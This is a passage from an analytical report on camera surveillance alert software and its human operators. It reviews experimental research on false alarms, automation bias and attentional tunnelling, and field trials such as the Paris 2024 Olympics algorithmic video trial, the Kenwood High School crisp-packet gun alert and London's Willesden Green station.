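The second experiment let participants inspect the container, which took about eight seconds away from their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, most people checked nearly every one, and about 98% of their decisions were correct. When only 30% were false, 82% of decisions were correct, because people checked less and accepted more false alarms. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in the third experiment made little difference.

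In the fourth experiment, Manzey and colleagues used the short check again but added another task. Three of the 12 people with the least precise alarms now ignored more than 90% of them. The extra workload therefore did more to bring back the cry-wolf effect than a longer check had. This is a concern for control rooms like the one Baillie studied, where emergency calls take priority over the cameras.

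Clips probably help operators less than these experiments suggest, for two reasons. Participants who checked an alert always learned whether it was correct, but a few seconds of video of a bag on a platform may not show whether its owner has left. Participants also worked in sessions of about 13 minutes, too short to show how they would treat false alarms after months in the job.

The experiments also give little evidence that false alarms reduce reliance. Participants trusted the absence of an alarm when it was usually correct, even if most alarms were false. The reduction that Dixon's and Wiczorek's groups found may therefore depend on the task.

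In an alert-driven interface, the cry-wolf effect could be hard to see in a log. An operator who must close every alert can still open the clip, glance at it and dismiss it, and the log would show full compliance.

### The 70% estimate

In a 2007 synthesis of 16 studies, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an alarm is worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70%. They scored 35 comparisons by whether people did significantly better or worse with an imperfect aid than without one, then fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

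Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, including those in which it correctly gives no alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The two can differ greatly when events are rare, as the 100-camera example shows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 16 / 160 | 10% |
| Reliability | (16 + 143,836) / 144,000 | 99.90% |
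| Reliability with the software switched off | 143,980 / 144,000 | 99.99% |

The software would score higher on this measure if someone switched it off. A supplier's claim to be well above the 70% mark may be correct even if nearly all of the system's alerts are false. The estimate also does not justify rejecting software because its precision is below 70%.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) met the same problem in *Separation Management*, when they assessed software that warns American air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. With data from Chicago, the software's reliability was 94.8% and its precision was 24.5%. When they left out the cases where the software correctly gave no alert, its reliability also fell to about 24%. Whether the software passes therefore depends largely on which periods without an alert are counted.

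They also repeated the synthesis with a stricter method and 12 studies, and estimated the crossover at 65%. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the estimate's similarity to the earlier one is less reassuring than it looks. Only two of the 12 studies, both from the same research group, found that an aid did harm, and without them there would have been no crossover to estimate.

Rein and colleagues found no reliable relation between precision and benefit. In one artificial search task, students did much better with an aid even though only 23% of its alerts were correct. But novices have more room to improve, and the researchers warn that imperfect alerts may be more likely to harm experts who already perform well.

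A more basic reason not to apply the 70% figure to an alert-driven interface is that Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could still see all the information they would have had without the aid. Those people could ignore a bad alarm and do the task themselves, which operators who see only alerts cannot do.

### Rare events in a queue of clips

Even an operator who carefully watches every clip may miss real events because they are rare, which psychologists call the rare-target effect or prevalence effect. In the baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) described earlier, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rarer. When "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, people have reason to give it sooner and to want more evidence before reporting a target.

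The software's precision determines how rare real events are among the clips an operator watches. It therefore affects how many of those events the operator recognises, as well as how much time false alerts waste. The baggage figures allow a rough estimate for the two thresholds in the 200-camera example.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clips showing a real event | 2.2% | 15% |
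| Real events reaching the operator per shift | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Share the operator might miss | about 25% | about 14% |
| Real events the operator recognises | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The looser threshold still does better, but its advantage shrinks from 0.8 events per shift to 0.3, and it adds about 145 clips to the queue. A second-stage filter that removed mostly false alerts would shorten the queue and make real events a larger share of it.

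These numbers are only illustrative. Operators might miss fewer events than the table suggests, because a clip with a red box around the suspicious part is easier to search than a bag full of overlapping objects, but a brief or ambiguous event could be harder to spot. Real events are still far more common among alerts than in raw footage, so the rare-target effect does not justify going back to the video wall alone.

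### Evidence from air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have dealt with false alerts for decades. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were a nuisance in American centres handling aircraft between airports. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figure was 91%. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they may have misclassified real alerts that controllers ignored.

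Frequent false alerts do not always reduce operators' compliance. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts, respond to them late or let aircraft get too close.

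This is the best evidence here against a general cry-wolf effect, because it comes from professionals doing their real jobs. It also suggests that controllers coped with false alerts because they had a radar display and treated the alert as a backup. They often saw a conflict developing and changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. The nearest equivalent is an operator who has a video wall as well as alerts. An operator with only clips can't anticipate an alert, so the finding is much less reassuring about that arrangement.

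The alerts were also probably much more precise than many camera alerts. About half were true, compared with 2.2% at the looser threshold and perhaps 0.2% in the live airport test that Neyland describes. Even the least precise alarms in Manzey's experiments were correct 10% of the time.

A system can have low precision and still produce few alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system, and experts judged 313 of them false. That precision is nearly as bad as at the airport, but the alerts came about once a day over 11 months, while the airport software produced one every eight seconds. Controllers might learn to distrust the West African alerts, but checking them would add little to their workload.

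### Alert fatigue

People often use "alert fatigue" for both distrust and exhaustion, although the two call for different remedies. An operator who has learned that 98% of alerts are false may carelessly dismiss the next one even at the start of a shift. More precise alerts should help with that, but a break probably won't. An operator worn out by six hours of clips may miss an event even when the alerts are good. A control room could tell the two apart by comparing how operators handle similar real alerts early and late in a shift, while keeping the share of false alerts steady.

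None of the experiments by Dixon, Bliss, Manzey and Wiczorek used camera operators or directly measured alert fatigue over a working shift. The closest comparison may be with cyber security analysts, who also sort long queues of mostly false alerts. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, write that analysts' mistakes "invariably begin to snowball" as they continue. "Invariably" is too strong for this kind of work in general, because specialists reading mammograms in England found as many cancers at the end of a long session as at the start.

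*EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2023) is closer to camera surveillance but does not measure alert fatigue. Zhou and Liao warn that low thresholds make most alerts false and may lead people to ignore them. In their experiment, 70 construction workers judged still pictures of building sites for about 14 minutes, without any alerts. They recorded the workers' brain activity to see whether software could identify those who were bad at spotting hazards. Their proposed system would lower the alert threshold for these workers. This might catch hazards the workers would otherwise miss, but they would also receive the most false alerts and be the least able to recognise them as false.

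## Missed events, complacency and automation bias

Operators who get too many false alerts may come to trust the software too little. Others trust it too much, which leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator overlooks an event, such as a fight, because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong alert although other evidence contradicts it, for example by reporting an umbrella as a rifle because the alert said "weapon".

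Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and it leads mainly to omission errors. Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the other evidence justifies, and it leads mainly to commission errors. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues make the same distinction in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Other researchers count both errors as automation bias, and the EU's AI Act uses the term for over-reliance in general, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The narrower usage suits control rooms because operators need a clear view of the flagged event to avoid a commission error and a view of everything else to avoid an omission error.

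### A computer that was right 94% of the time

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

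Half the students also had an aid that announced events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make both kinds of error, and told them that all the other instruments were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
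| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

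On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. All of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. Telling operators that software makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough, because these students already knew the aid could be wrong and still didn't check.

In the 1999 study, students with the automated aid did better than those without it across all 100 events, but worse on the events where the aid failed. According to the paper's abstract, people without automation outperformed those with it, and *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), in the trade magazine Aviation Today, took the results as a reason to worry about modern cockpits. Both are fair readings of the events where the aid failed. Control room software could easily have the same effect, raising the total number of events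 detected while operators become worse at detecting the ones it misses.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained both problems mainly through attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A student tracking a moving target with a joystick has to keep looking at it, so the gauges are easy to neglect if a computer is already monitoring them. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, which makes it easier to neglect them again. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it.

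Camera operators also have competing tasks, such as the emergency calls in Baillie's control room. If the attention account is right, even a conscientious operator there would check unflagged cameras least when the telephones are busiest.

Some of this neglect is sensible. When events are as rare as in the invented 100-camera room, an operator who answers the telephone instead of checking a quiet camera has probably made the right choice. An operator who checked as often as the software's reliability warranted would still miss some events, so a missed event does not prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers would need to know how often the operator should have checked, which few experiments establish.

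### When there is nothing else to check

The students in the flight experiment could have looked at the gauges. Operators who see only alerts and clips have nothing else to check, so they can't catch an event that the software missed, however attentive they are. Hodgetts and colleagues warn that operators may become complacent and leave detection to the software because they believe it will catch everything. An alert-driven interface with no general view leaves detection to the software by design, whether or not operators trust it.

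Write *s* for the software's sensitivity, *h* for the share of flagged events that operators recognise, and *g* for the share of unflagged events that they notice for themselves. The share of all events detected is then

*D* = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*g*.

Complacency lowers *g*, and removing the general view sets it to zero. When *g* is zero, training, rest breaks and warnings can improve only *h*, and *D* cannot exceed *s*.

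The size of the loss depends on whether the event is on the software's list. At the looser threshold in the 200-camera example, the software flags 90% of listed events and operators might recognise 75% of those, so a room without a general view detects 67.5% of listed events. If operators with a video wall noticed 5% of the unflagged ones, the figure would rise only to 68%, so with this many cameras a general view is a weak safeguard against missing listed events. The software flags no unlisted events (*s* is zero), so the room with the wall would detect 5% of them and the room without it would detect none.

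### How marking one thing hides another

Operators can also miss an event that is visible in the clip. Alert software often draws a box around whatever triggered the alert, and such marks, which psychologists call cues, affect how people search the rest of the picture. According to *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), Yeh and Wickens found that people searching military terrain found marked targets more accurately but missed more of the unmarked ones. This is usually called attentional tunnelling.

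Müller and colleagues tested the effect with pictures of chocolate. In their second experiment, 30 people looked at a mould of 81 chocolate bars and decided within five seconds whether one had a small fracture. They first read a message saying whether software had classified the mould as faulty. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers simulated the software to control its errors. In 10% of trials, the message was correct but the box marked an intact bar instead of the fractured one.

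| Share of wrong decisions | Message only | Message and red box |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the fracture | 33% | 2% |
| Box on an intact bar, fracture elsewhere | 29% | 54% |
| All trials | 24% | 13% |

The red box nearly halved the overall error rate. But when the box was in the wrong place, people missed the fracture more than half the time, even though they had received a correct message that the mould was faulty.

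Eye tracking helps to explain why. With a misplaced box, people's eyes landed on the fracture in 54% of trials, down from 75% without the box. This drop of 21 percentage points is nearly as large as the 25-point rise in errors. Consistent with the attention account, most of the extra errors therefore probably came from people who never looked at the fracture, rather than people who saw it but trusted the box.

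The strength of the effect depends on the task and the mark. In the first experiment, which included faults that were easier to see, a misplaced box raised errors by 10 points rather than 25. Müller and colleagues also cite an experiment with radiological images in which a full circle around a suspected tumour helped people find tumours inside it more than a broken outline did, but made them worse at finding tumours outside it. A more prominent box may therefore help operators more with what is inside it and hinder them more with what is outside.

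Alert software might put a box around an unattended suitcase while a pickpocket steals a wallet two metres away. The operator sees the owner come back for the suitcase and correctly dismisses the alert. The log records a false alert, and nobody counts the theft as a miss, although it was on the operator's screen.

### Baggage X-rays

Airport baggage screening provides better evidence because the people tested do the job for a living. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analyses results from 99 screeners who searched realistic X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives. Simulated software marked possible explosives with a red frame. It flagged 75% of the bombs and raised 32 false alarms per screener.

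One group saw wrong alarms only on harmless bags. Another saw them only on bags that contained a gun or a knife, but the frame marked a different part of the bag. A third group saw both kinds. Screeners in the two groups with misplaced frames detected fewer knives, a difference of about 8%. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less clear.

Screeners recognised that most of the misplaced frames did not mark bombs, but they still missed more knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. It would be worrying if camera operators did the same, checking only the object that an alert marks.

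The results for bombs are more encouraging. The professional screeners detected 90% to 93% of them, depending on the group, although the software had flagged only 75%. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs the software missed. They could do this because every bag appeared on their screen in full, whether or not there was an alarm.

The main obstacle to applying the X-ray result to an alert-driven interface is that the operator sees only flagged clips. A screener who saw only flagged bags would have found none of the unflagged bombs. The evidence applies better within a clip, where the operator, like the screener, looks at a picture with part of it framed and may need to notice something important outside the frame.

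Two other differences probably make the experiment's results better than those in a real control room would be. Almost a quarter of the images contained a bomb, gun or knife. Real threats are extremely rare, so Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more harm in practice. An X-ray image also stays still, whereas in a clip the pickpocket may be visible for two seconds while the operator is looking at the suitcase.

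Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search, so that the first screener cannot dismiss the alarm. Airports can do this because the second search only requires swabbing or opening a bag. A control room with 160 false alerts a shift could not send a guard to each one, and the response to a gun alert may involve armed police.

### Mammograms

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms has produced similar errors. Müller and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Alberdi's group in which marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that a patient was free of cancer when the cancer was elsewhere in the image. They also suggest that people may take an image with no marks as a sign that everything is fine, which would increase omission errors.

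The effect also depends on the reader. According to the same summary, a later analysis by Alberdi's group found that marks helped less able readers but made the most able ones worse. If camera alerts work the same way, a trial could show a modest average benefit even though the best operators were detecting less than before.

The findings justify testing for the same problem in control rooms, but they are a poor basis for predicting its size there, because readers have the whole image and no moving scene to follow.

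### Experiments with camera footage

Few experiments have tested these effects with surveillance footage. Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore studied semi-automated surveillance, in which software helps an operator detect and follow people. They were particularly interested in whether showing operators how confident the software is helps them. An operator who sees that the software is nearly sure about one alert and doubtful about another can spend longer on the doubtful one.

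*Automatic Components of Integrated CCTV Surveillance Systems* (2009) reported that operators' workload fell significantly when they received reliable confidence information. Making the software more accurate or changing what it could do had no detectable effect on workload. A fuller study, *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance* (2013), used a simulated system with different levels of confidence information. Dadashi and colleagues measured workload, reliance on the software, and performance on a simultaneous second task, which indicates spare mental capacity. Reliable confidence information again reduced workload and left people with more spare capacity.

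Spare capacity is useful if the attention account is right, because overload can keep people from checking. But a lower workload does not prove that people detected more. They could also have checked less, which would be complacency if the software was not reliable enough to justify it. The benefit also depended on the confidence information being reliable. If software classifies an umbrella as a rifle with 95% confidence, the operator has another reason to accept the alert and make a commission error. And when an event produces no alert, the operator has no confidence score to question.

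Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, measured detection directly in 30 people, half of whom they trained in surveillance. Everyone watched a 20-minute video of a crowd and pointed out abnormal behaviour that could disturb the people walking. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with software marking behaviour it had classified as abnormal.

| Average change with AI help | Untrained | Trained |
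|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviours detected | +14.5 | +18.3 |
| Mistaken reports | +8.6 | No significant change |
| Response time | 1.8 seconds faster | 1.1 seconds faster |
| Trust, on a scale of 100 | +16 | No significant change |
| Confidence in own decisions, on a scale of 100 | +22 | No significant change |

Untrained people made about six extra mistakes for every ten extra detections. They also became more confident, although more of what they reported was wrong. They may have shown automation bias by accepting the software's false detections along with its correct ones, or the software's marks may have made them more willing to report anything unusual. Ameen and colleagues do not say how many of the mistakes matched something the software had marked, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

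Participants always did the session with AI second, and they seem to have watched the same video both times. They may therefore have detected some of the extra events because they remembered them or had learned what to look for. Familiarity explains the extra mistakes less well, since a second viewing should help people to recognise harmless behaviour.

The comparison between trained and untrained people avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. Without AI, trained people detected about 26 more behaviours than untrained people and made about 12 fewer mistakes. Training alone therefore increased detections more than AI alone did, and it reduced mistakes, while AI alone increased them. Untrained people with AI made the most mistakes, which may be a risk for managers who buy alert software in order to hire less experienced operators.

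Participants in this experiment could see the whole video, including everything the software had not marked, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who see only clips.

### The Kenwood High School alert

A false alert can have serious consequences even when somebody correctly rejects it, as a case in Maryland shows. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. He had been eating a bag of crisps after football practice. Police arrived, by his account with guns drawn, made him kneel, and handcuffed and searched him. He was unarmed. The software had apparently mistaken the crisp packet for a gun because of the way he held it.

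People had checked the image before the police came. Omnilert said its monitoring staff reviewed the detection and passed it to the school district's safety team. The safety team found no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the school's principal had also received the alert and did not realise that the team had cancelled it. The principal reported a possible weapon to the police officer assigned to the school, who asked the local precinct for support.

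Omnilert's reviewers may have made a commission error, or they may have deliberately forwarded a doubtful image because missing a gun could lead to deaths. The safety team was right to cancel the alert. Automation bias therefore explains only part of what happened, and perhaps none of it. The more obvious failure was that the cancelled alert remained active for somebody who could call the police. The superintendent said afterwards that the program had done what it was supposed to do. That is a defensible description of the software and its reviewers, but not of the whole process, which ended with a student in handcuffs.

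The case also shows why how people's decisions combine matters more than how many people check an alert. Suppose three people each wrongly accept 10% of false alerts, and their errors are independent. If all three must agree before anyone calls the police, only 0.1% of false alerts lead to a call. If any one of them can call, 27% do. If each person also wrongly dismisses 10% of alerts about real guns, 27% of those alerts would not lead to a call when all three must agree, compared with 0.1% when any one of them can call.

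A school may reasonably prefer to let anyone call, given what is at stake. It then has to accept more false calls, and it needs a cancellation to reach everyone who received the alert and anyone they told.

### Officers judging face matches

Police officers who use live facial recognition have to make a similar check. The software compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to a possible match, and they decide whether to stop the person. Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021) studied British police trials of the technology in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing*. They found that officers' discretion affected the outcome, because a match had no consequence until somebody acted on it. But the software and how the police had set up the operation also affected that discretion, by giving officers a reason to suspect a particular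 person.

Fussey and the human rights lawyer Daragh Murray analysed 42 matches in an earlier report on the London trials, which gives some idea of how well the check worked. Officers rejected 16 matches as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people and found that 14 were not the person on the watchlist.

Officers did not accept every match the software produced. Yet even if all 16 rejections were correct, they rejected just over half of the false matches (16 of 30). Some of the other 14 stops may reflect automation bias. Officers may also have doubted a match and asked for identification to settle it. This is an easy check for them, but it puts the burden of the software's error on the person they stop.

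## Results from live trials

The London police trials of facial recognition tested a single kind of alert. France ran a much broader trial around the 2024 Olympics, using software that could alert staff to a range of situations, from abandoned bags to fires. Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the town of Cannes used it at about 30 events, in some 70 places and on around 800 cameras, at a cost of roughly €0.9 million. SNCF has an obvious use for such software, since it has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen operators to watch them.

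The law authorising the trial required an official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee included parliamentarians, academics, lawyers and representatives of the organisations that used the software, and those organisations supplied the figures. That is a reason for caution, although many of the figures are unfavourable to the software.

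### What the software could look for

A government decree limited the software to eight types of event:

- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement, such as a sudden rush
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

The software could detect an abandoned object but not search for its owner, the function that airport operators in Neyland's account had wanted most. SNCF and RATP wanted it too, and had joined a European project, PREVENT, to develop software that would link a bag to its owner by features such as the colour of their clothes. The new law led them to cancel the tests they had planned for 2024. Operators could still follow a person by eye from camera to camera.

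The organisers also ruled out software that learns while in use. The suppliers trained their products beforehand, and operators' decisions did not change them afterwards. If the software mistook a cleaner's bucket for luggage, dismissing the alert did not stop it from making the same mistake again. The suppliers improved their products during the trial, but could install only some of the updates in time for the Games.

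Working staff used only two products. SNCF, RATP and the Paris police used software from Wintics, and Cannes used software from Videtics.

### What operators saw

All four organisations kept their ordinary camera systems, so the trial did not test an interface without a general view. At SNCF, each alert identified the camera, the time and the type of event. It appeared in the video system operators already used, where they could open any of 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region and view the scene from other angles.

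The software did not mark anything on the picture, so operators had to work out what had caused the alert, which was sometimes difficult. SNCF preferred having no marker because it wanted operators to analyse the picture without the software's influence, while RATP would have liked one. The experiments with misplaced red boxes give SNCF's view some support, but a marker might have helped operators recognise false alerts faster.

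RATP sent alerts to a separate room. Staff there checked the flagged camera and neighbouring cameras, working in pairs when in doubt, and called the security control room about anything that looked real. The control room therefore never received most alerts.

Cannes also used a separate room, with one municipal police officer on each shift. The rules allowed only police officers to use the software, so the town's regular camera operators could not take part. Their managers regretted this because the operators knew the cameras and the area.

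The Paris police put the software on dedicated consoles in their command rooms. Officers had to use three different interfaces and keep a log in a spreadsheet. Alerts made no sound, so somebody had to keep watching an additional screen, although the software was supposed to relieve people of constant watching.

### Setting up the cameras

Staff had to prepare each camera before the software could use it. They chose the events to detect, drew the detection zone on the picture and set thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre. They then ran the software on live pictures without acting on its alerts, and adjusted the settings. An Interior Ministry representative had to be present throughout, which made it hard to find enough time. SNCF initially spent nearly two weeks on this preparation and RATP spent ten days before the Olympics, but the Paris police at first had less than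 three days per event.

Zones are hard to draw because a camera image is flat. When someone stands safely on a platform, their head and shoulders may overlap the track in the image, and the software may place them on the rails. Staff redrew the zones to cover only the dangerous area. They had adjusted many cameras in fine weather, and when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics, the software flagged puddles as abandoned objects. Some cameras had to be switched off for a time.

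SNCF's figures suggest that the preparation helped. During 23 days of setup, 437 of 662 alerts (66%) were false. Once the software was in live use by operators, 43% of alerts about intrusions and abandoned objects were false.

However, some of the apparent accuracy came from setting very high thresholds for alerts. Users often set the overcrowding alert to require more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics. These settings spared operators false alerts, but nobody measured how many real events the system missed as a result.

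### Results by event type

The Comité d'évaluation found large differences between types of event.

| Event | Tested by | Result | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | All four | Generally good | People standing next to the zone, shadows, branches, animals |
| Wrong way | Paris police, Cannes | Generally good | Directions reversed in the settings for a marathon |
| Overcrowding | All four | Generally good | People too close together to count |
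| Crowd movement | All four | Too few alerts to judge | Groups walking calmly in the same direction |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, RATP, Cannes | Uneven | Furniture, reflections, people sitting still |
| Weapon | Cannes | Uneven, but improved | Outstretched arms, bag straps, pushchairs |
| Fire | Paris police, Cannes | Very poor | Headlights, illuminated signs |
| Person on the ground | Paris police, Cannes | Very poor | Objects of a similar size, a kerb |

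The software did best when an event depended mainly on where somebody was or which way they were moving. Abandoned objects are harder to detect because the software must also determine whether they belong to anyone nearby. It raised false alerts when the owner was sitting, stood partly behind the luggage or wore clothes the colour of the floor. It also missed abandoned bags when a stranger walked up to them. Worse, it sometimes classified people sitting still, particularly homeless people, as objects.

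SNCF considered 21 (8%) of its 270 abandoned-object alerts from the Olympics relevant. It classed 168 as software errors, 94 of them caused by station furniture. The other 81 alerts were correct but concerned cleaning equipment.

### Correct alerts that needed no action

The cleaning equipment illustrates the committee's distinction between technical and operational false alerts. A technical false alert is a detection error, such as mistaking a shadow for a person on the track. An operational false alert is one where the software correctly detects something that requires no action from the operator, such as a maintenance worker who is allowed to be there. The table counts any alert without a technical error as correct, including operational false alerts.

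| User and period | Event | Alerts | Correct | Useful to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden area | 1,546 | 79% | 11 |
| | Overcrowding | 346 | 88% | 1 |
| | Abandoned object | 193 | 22% | 2 |
| SNCF, 56 days | Forbidden area | 893 | 74% | – |
| | Abandoned object | 629 | 33% | – |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Overcrowding | 401 | 90% | 55 across all four types |
| | Wrong way | 21 | 100% | |
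| | Fire | 7 | 57% | |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 100% | |

Three-quarters of RATP's 2,085 alerts were correct, a far higher share than in the live airport test. Yet only 14 were useful, or one in 149, so staff had to dismiss almost all of them. A more accurate detector would not have reduced their workload much, because most of the alerts they dismissed were correct. Fewer alerts about authorised workers would have helped more.

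The figures for useful alerts are not strictly comparable, because RATP counted alerts that staff passed to the security control room, whereas the Paris police counted alerts that led the command room to act. The police collected no statistics during the Olympics, on the grounds that officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

SNCF also reported that over 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. That rate would require about 685 correct intrusion alerts during the Olympics alone, but SNCF counted only 660 across all six events where it used the software.

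### Too many alerts in Cannes

Cannes first used its software at the film festival in May 2024. In 13 days, the software produced 37,194 alerts from 17 cameras, an average of about one every 30 seconds. SNCF averaged 28 alerts a day from as many as 300 cameras.

Officers at the festival processed 25,639 alerts, 69% of the total. None of these required anyone to go and look. Spending 30 seconds on every alert would have taken one officer 310 of the festival's 312 hours. Staff called the system "discouraging", and the town concluded that they could have spent their time better elsewhere.

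This is stronger evidence about overload than the airport test, because police officers on duty had to deal with the alerts. It still does not show whether they became careless, because the Comité d'évaluation does not report how long they spent on each alert or whether they wrongly dismissed any.

The same software worked better at later events, including the Christmas market. The town chose lower cameras, raised the thresholds and gave officers more screens and an electronic log so they could do other work between alerts. The software detected soldiers' rifles, whereas at the festival it had missed some police officers' guns, but it still made many errors. Officers went to the scene for only one alert, which concerned a blunt katana won at a fairground stall. Staff were much happier, but the committee gives no alert counts for these events, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

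### How often alerts led to action

Very few alerts led anyone to intervene. The Paris police recorded one intervention, over an intrusion at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF recorded seven, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. After one alert, an operator saw a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who, SNCF said, had been willing to crawl under a locomotive. An accident there could have killed someone and stopped trains to London for hours, so a few such alerts might justify many false ones.

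RATP claimed 62 interventions based directly on alerts, but the committee describes these as 62 cases that staff referred to the security control room, only some of which led to an intervention.

The Olympics were a poor time to test how useful the software could be. An average of 30,000 police and gendarmes a day were on duty in the Paris region, along with thousands of soldiers, and they usually noticed trouble themselves. One camera covered a side entrance to a stadium where police officers were already standing. The police were also reluctant to change how they worked during the Games, and they later acknowledged that officers had not fully adopted the software.

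The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored a large uninhabited area without permanent patrols. Officers on bicycles could get there quickly, and a drone could check an alert first. SNCF chose its stations on similar grounds. It left out those near the Stade de France because they had plenty of staff, and others because nobody could have arrived in time to act on an alert. Alerts seem to help most where there are too few people to notice an event but enough to respond to it.

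An incident outside the trial shows the value of being able to look around. During the Olympics, a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights in a row. Before the cause was known, the police considered using the software to detect anyone approaching, but the law did not clearly allow it and the paperwork would have taken too long. Instead, people identified the animal by looking through the camera pictures.

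### What staff thought

Staff at RATP and SNCF liked the software, and nearly all those the committee met wanted to keep it. In an SNCF survey, five of six operators favoured further trials. One operator said the false alerts did not bother him because he could always see what had caused them. This fits the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which people who could check alarms rarely ignored them. But SNCF's operators had volunteered for the trial and received only one or two alerts an hour, so their patience is weak evidence of how people would cope with Cannes's alerts.

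Officers in Paris were less convinced. One told the committee that the software was perhaps the future, but not the present. Staff at several organisations wanted more control over the software. SNCF's operators, for example, asked to be able to switch off alerts from a troublesome camera, which they could do only with an Interior Ministry representative.

### Willesden Green

Transport for London tried alerts at Willesden Green, a London Underground station. It began exploring the idea in 2021 and wanted to notify station staff in real time about how passengers were moving and behaving. According to PoliticsHome's *Test tube*, Transport for London connected all the station's existing cameras to the alert software.

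The trial ran from October 2022 to September 2023 and used 11 algorithms. It produced more than 44,000 alerts, 19,000 of which went to station staff in real time, according to Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* (2024), which relays a Wired investigation based on public records. That is about 120 alerts a day, of which staff received about 50. Unlike control room operators, these staff also had a station to run.

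It is unclear from these totals how many alerts were correct or what staff did about them. According to a French Interior Ministry comparison of other countries, which the Comité d'évaluation reproduces, assaults were hard to detect and passengers sometimes triggered an alert just by raising an arm. Police officers showed weapons to the cameras while the station was closed so that the software could learn to recognise them. The ministry considered that the trial served mainly to refine the algorithms. If so, the alert count may be a poor guide to what a finished system would produce.

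### Germany and Belgium

The same comparison briefly covers two German police projects. Mannheim launched a pilot of "intelligent video surveillance" at the end of 2018. Hamburg began a three-month trial in July 2023 on the Hansaplatz, a square in the St. Georg district. The Hamburg software looks for patterns of behaviour that typically indicate a crime, and does not use facial recognition. This is more ambitious than detecting someone in a forbidden area and may produce more false alerts, as London's difficulty with raised arms suggests. The ministry gives no alert counts or accuracy figures for either city, so it is impossible to tell from its account whether the software succeeded.

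Caroline Lequesne, a law lecturer on the committee, collected mixed reports from Belgium. In Brussels, by one account, police were overwhelmed by alarms and could not act on all of them. In two districts of Antwerp, software used against illegal dumping led to 87 fines in three weeks. It reportedly took 3.5 hours to process footage that would have taken an officer 70 hours. This compares only speed, and does not show whether an officer would have found more or less dumping.

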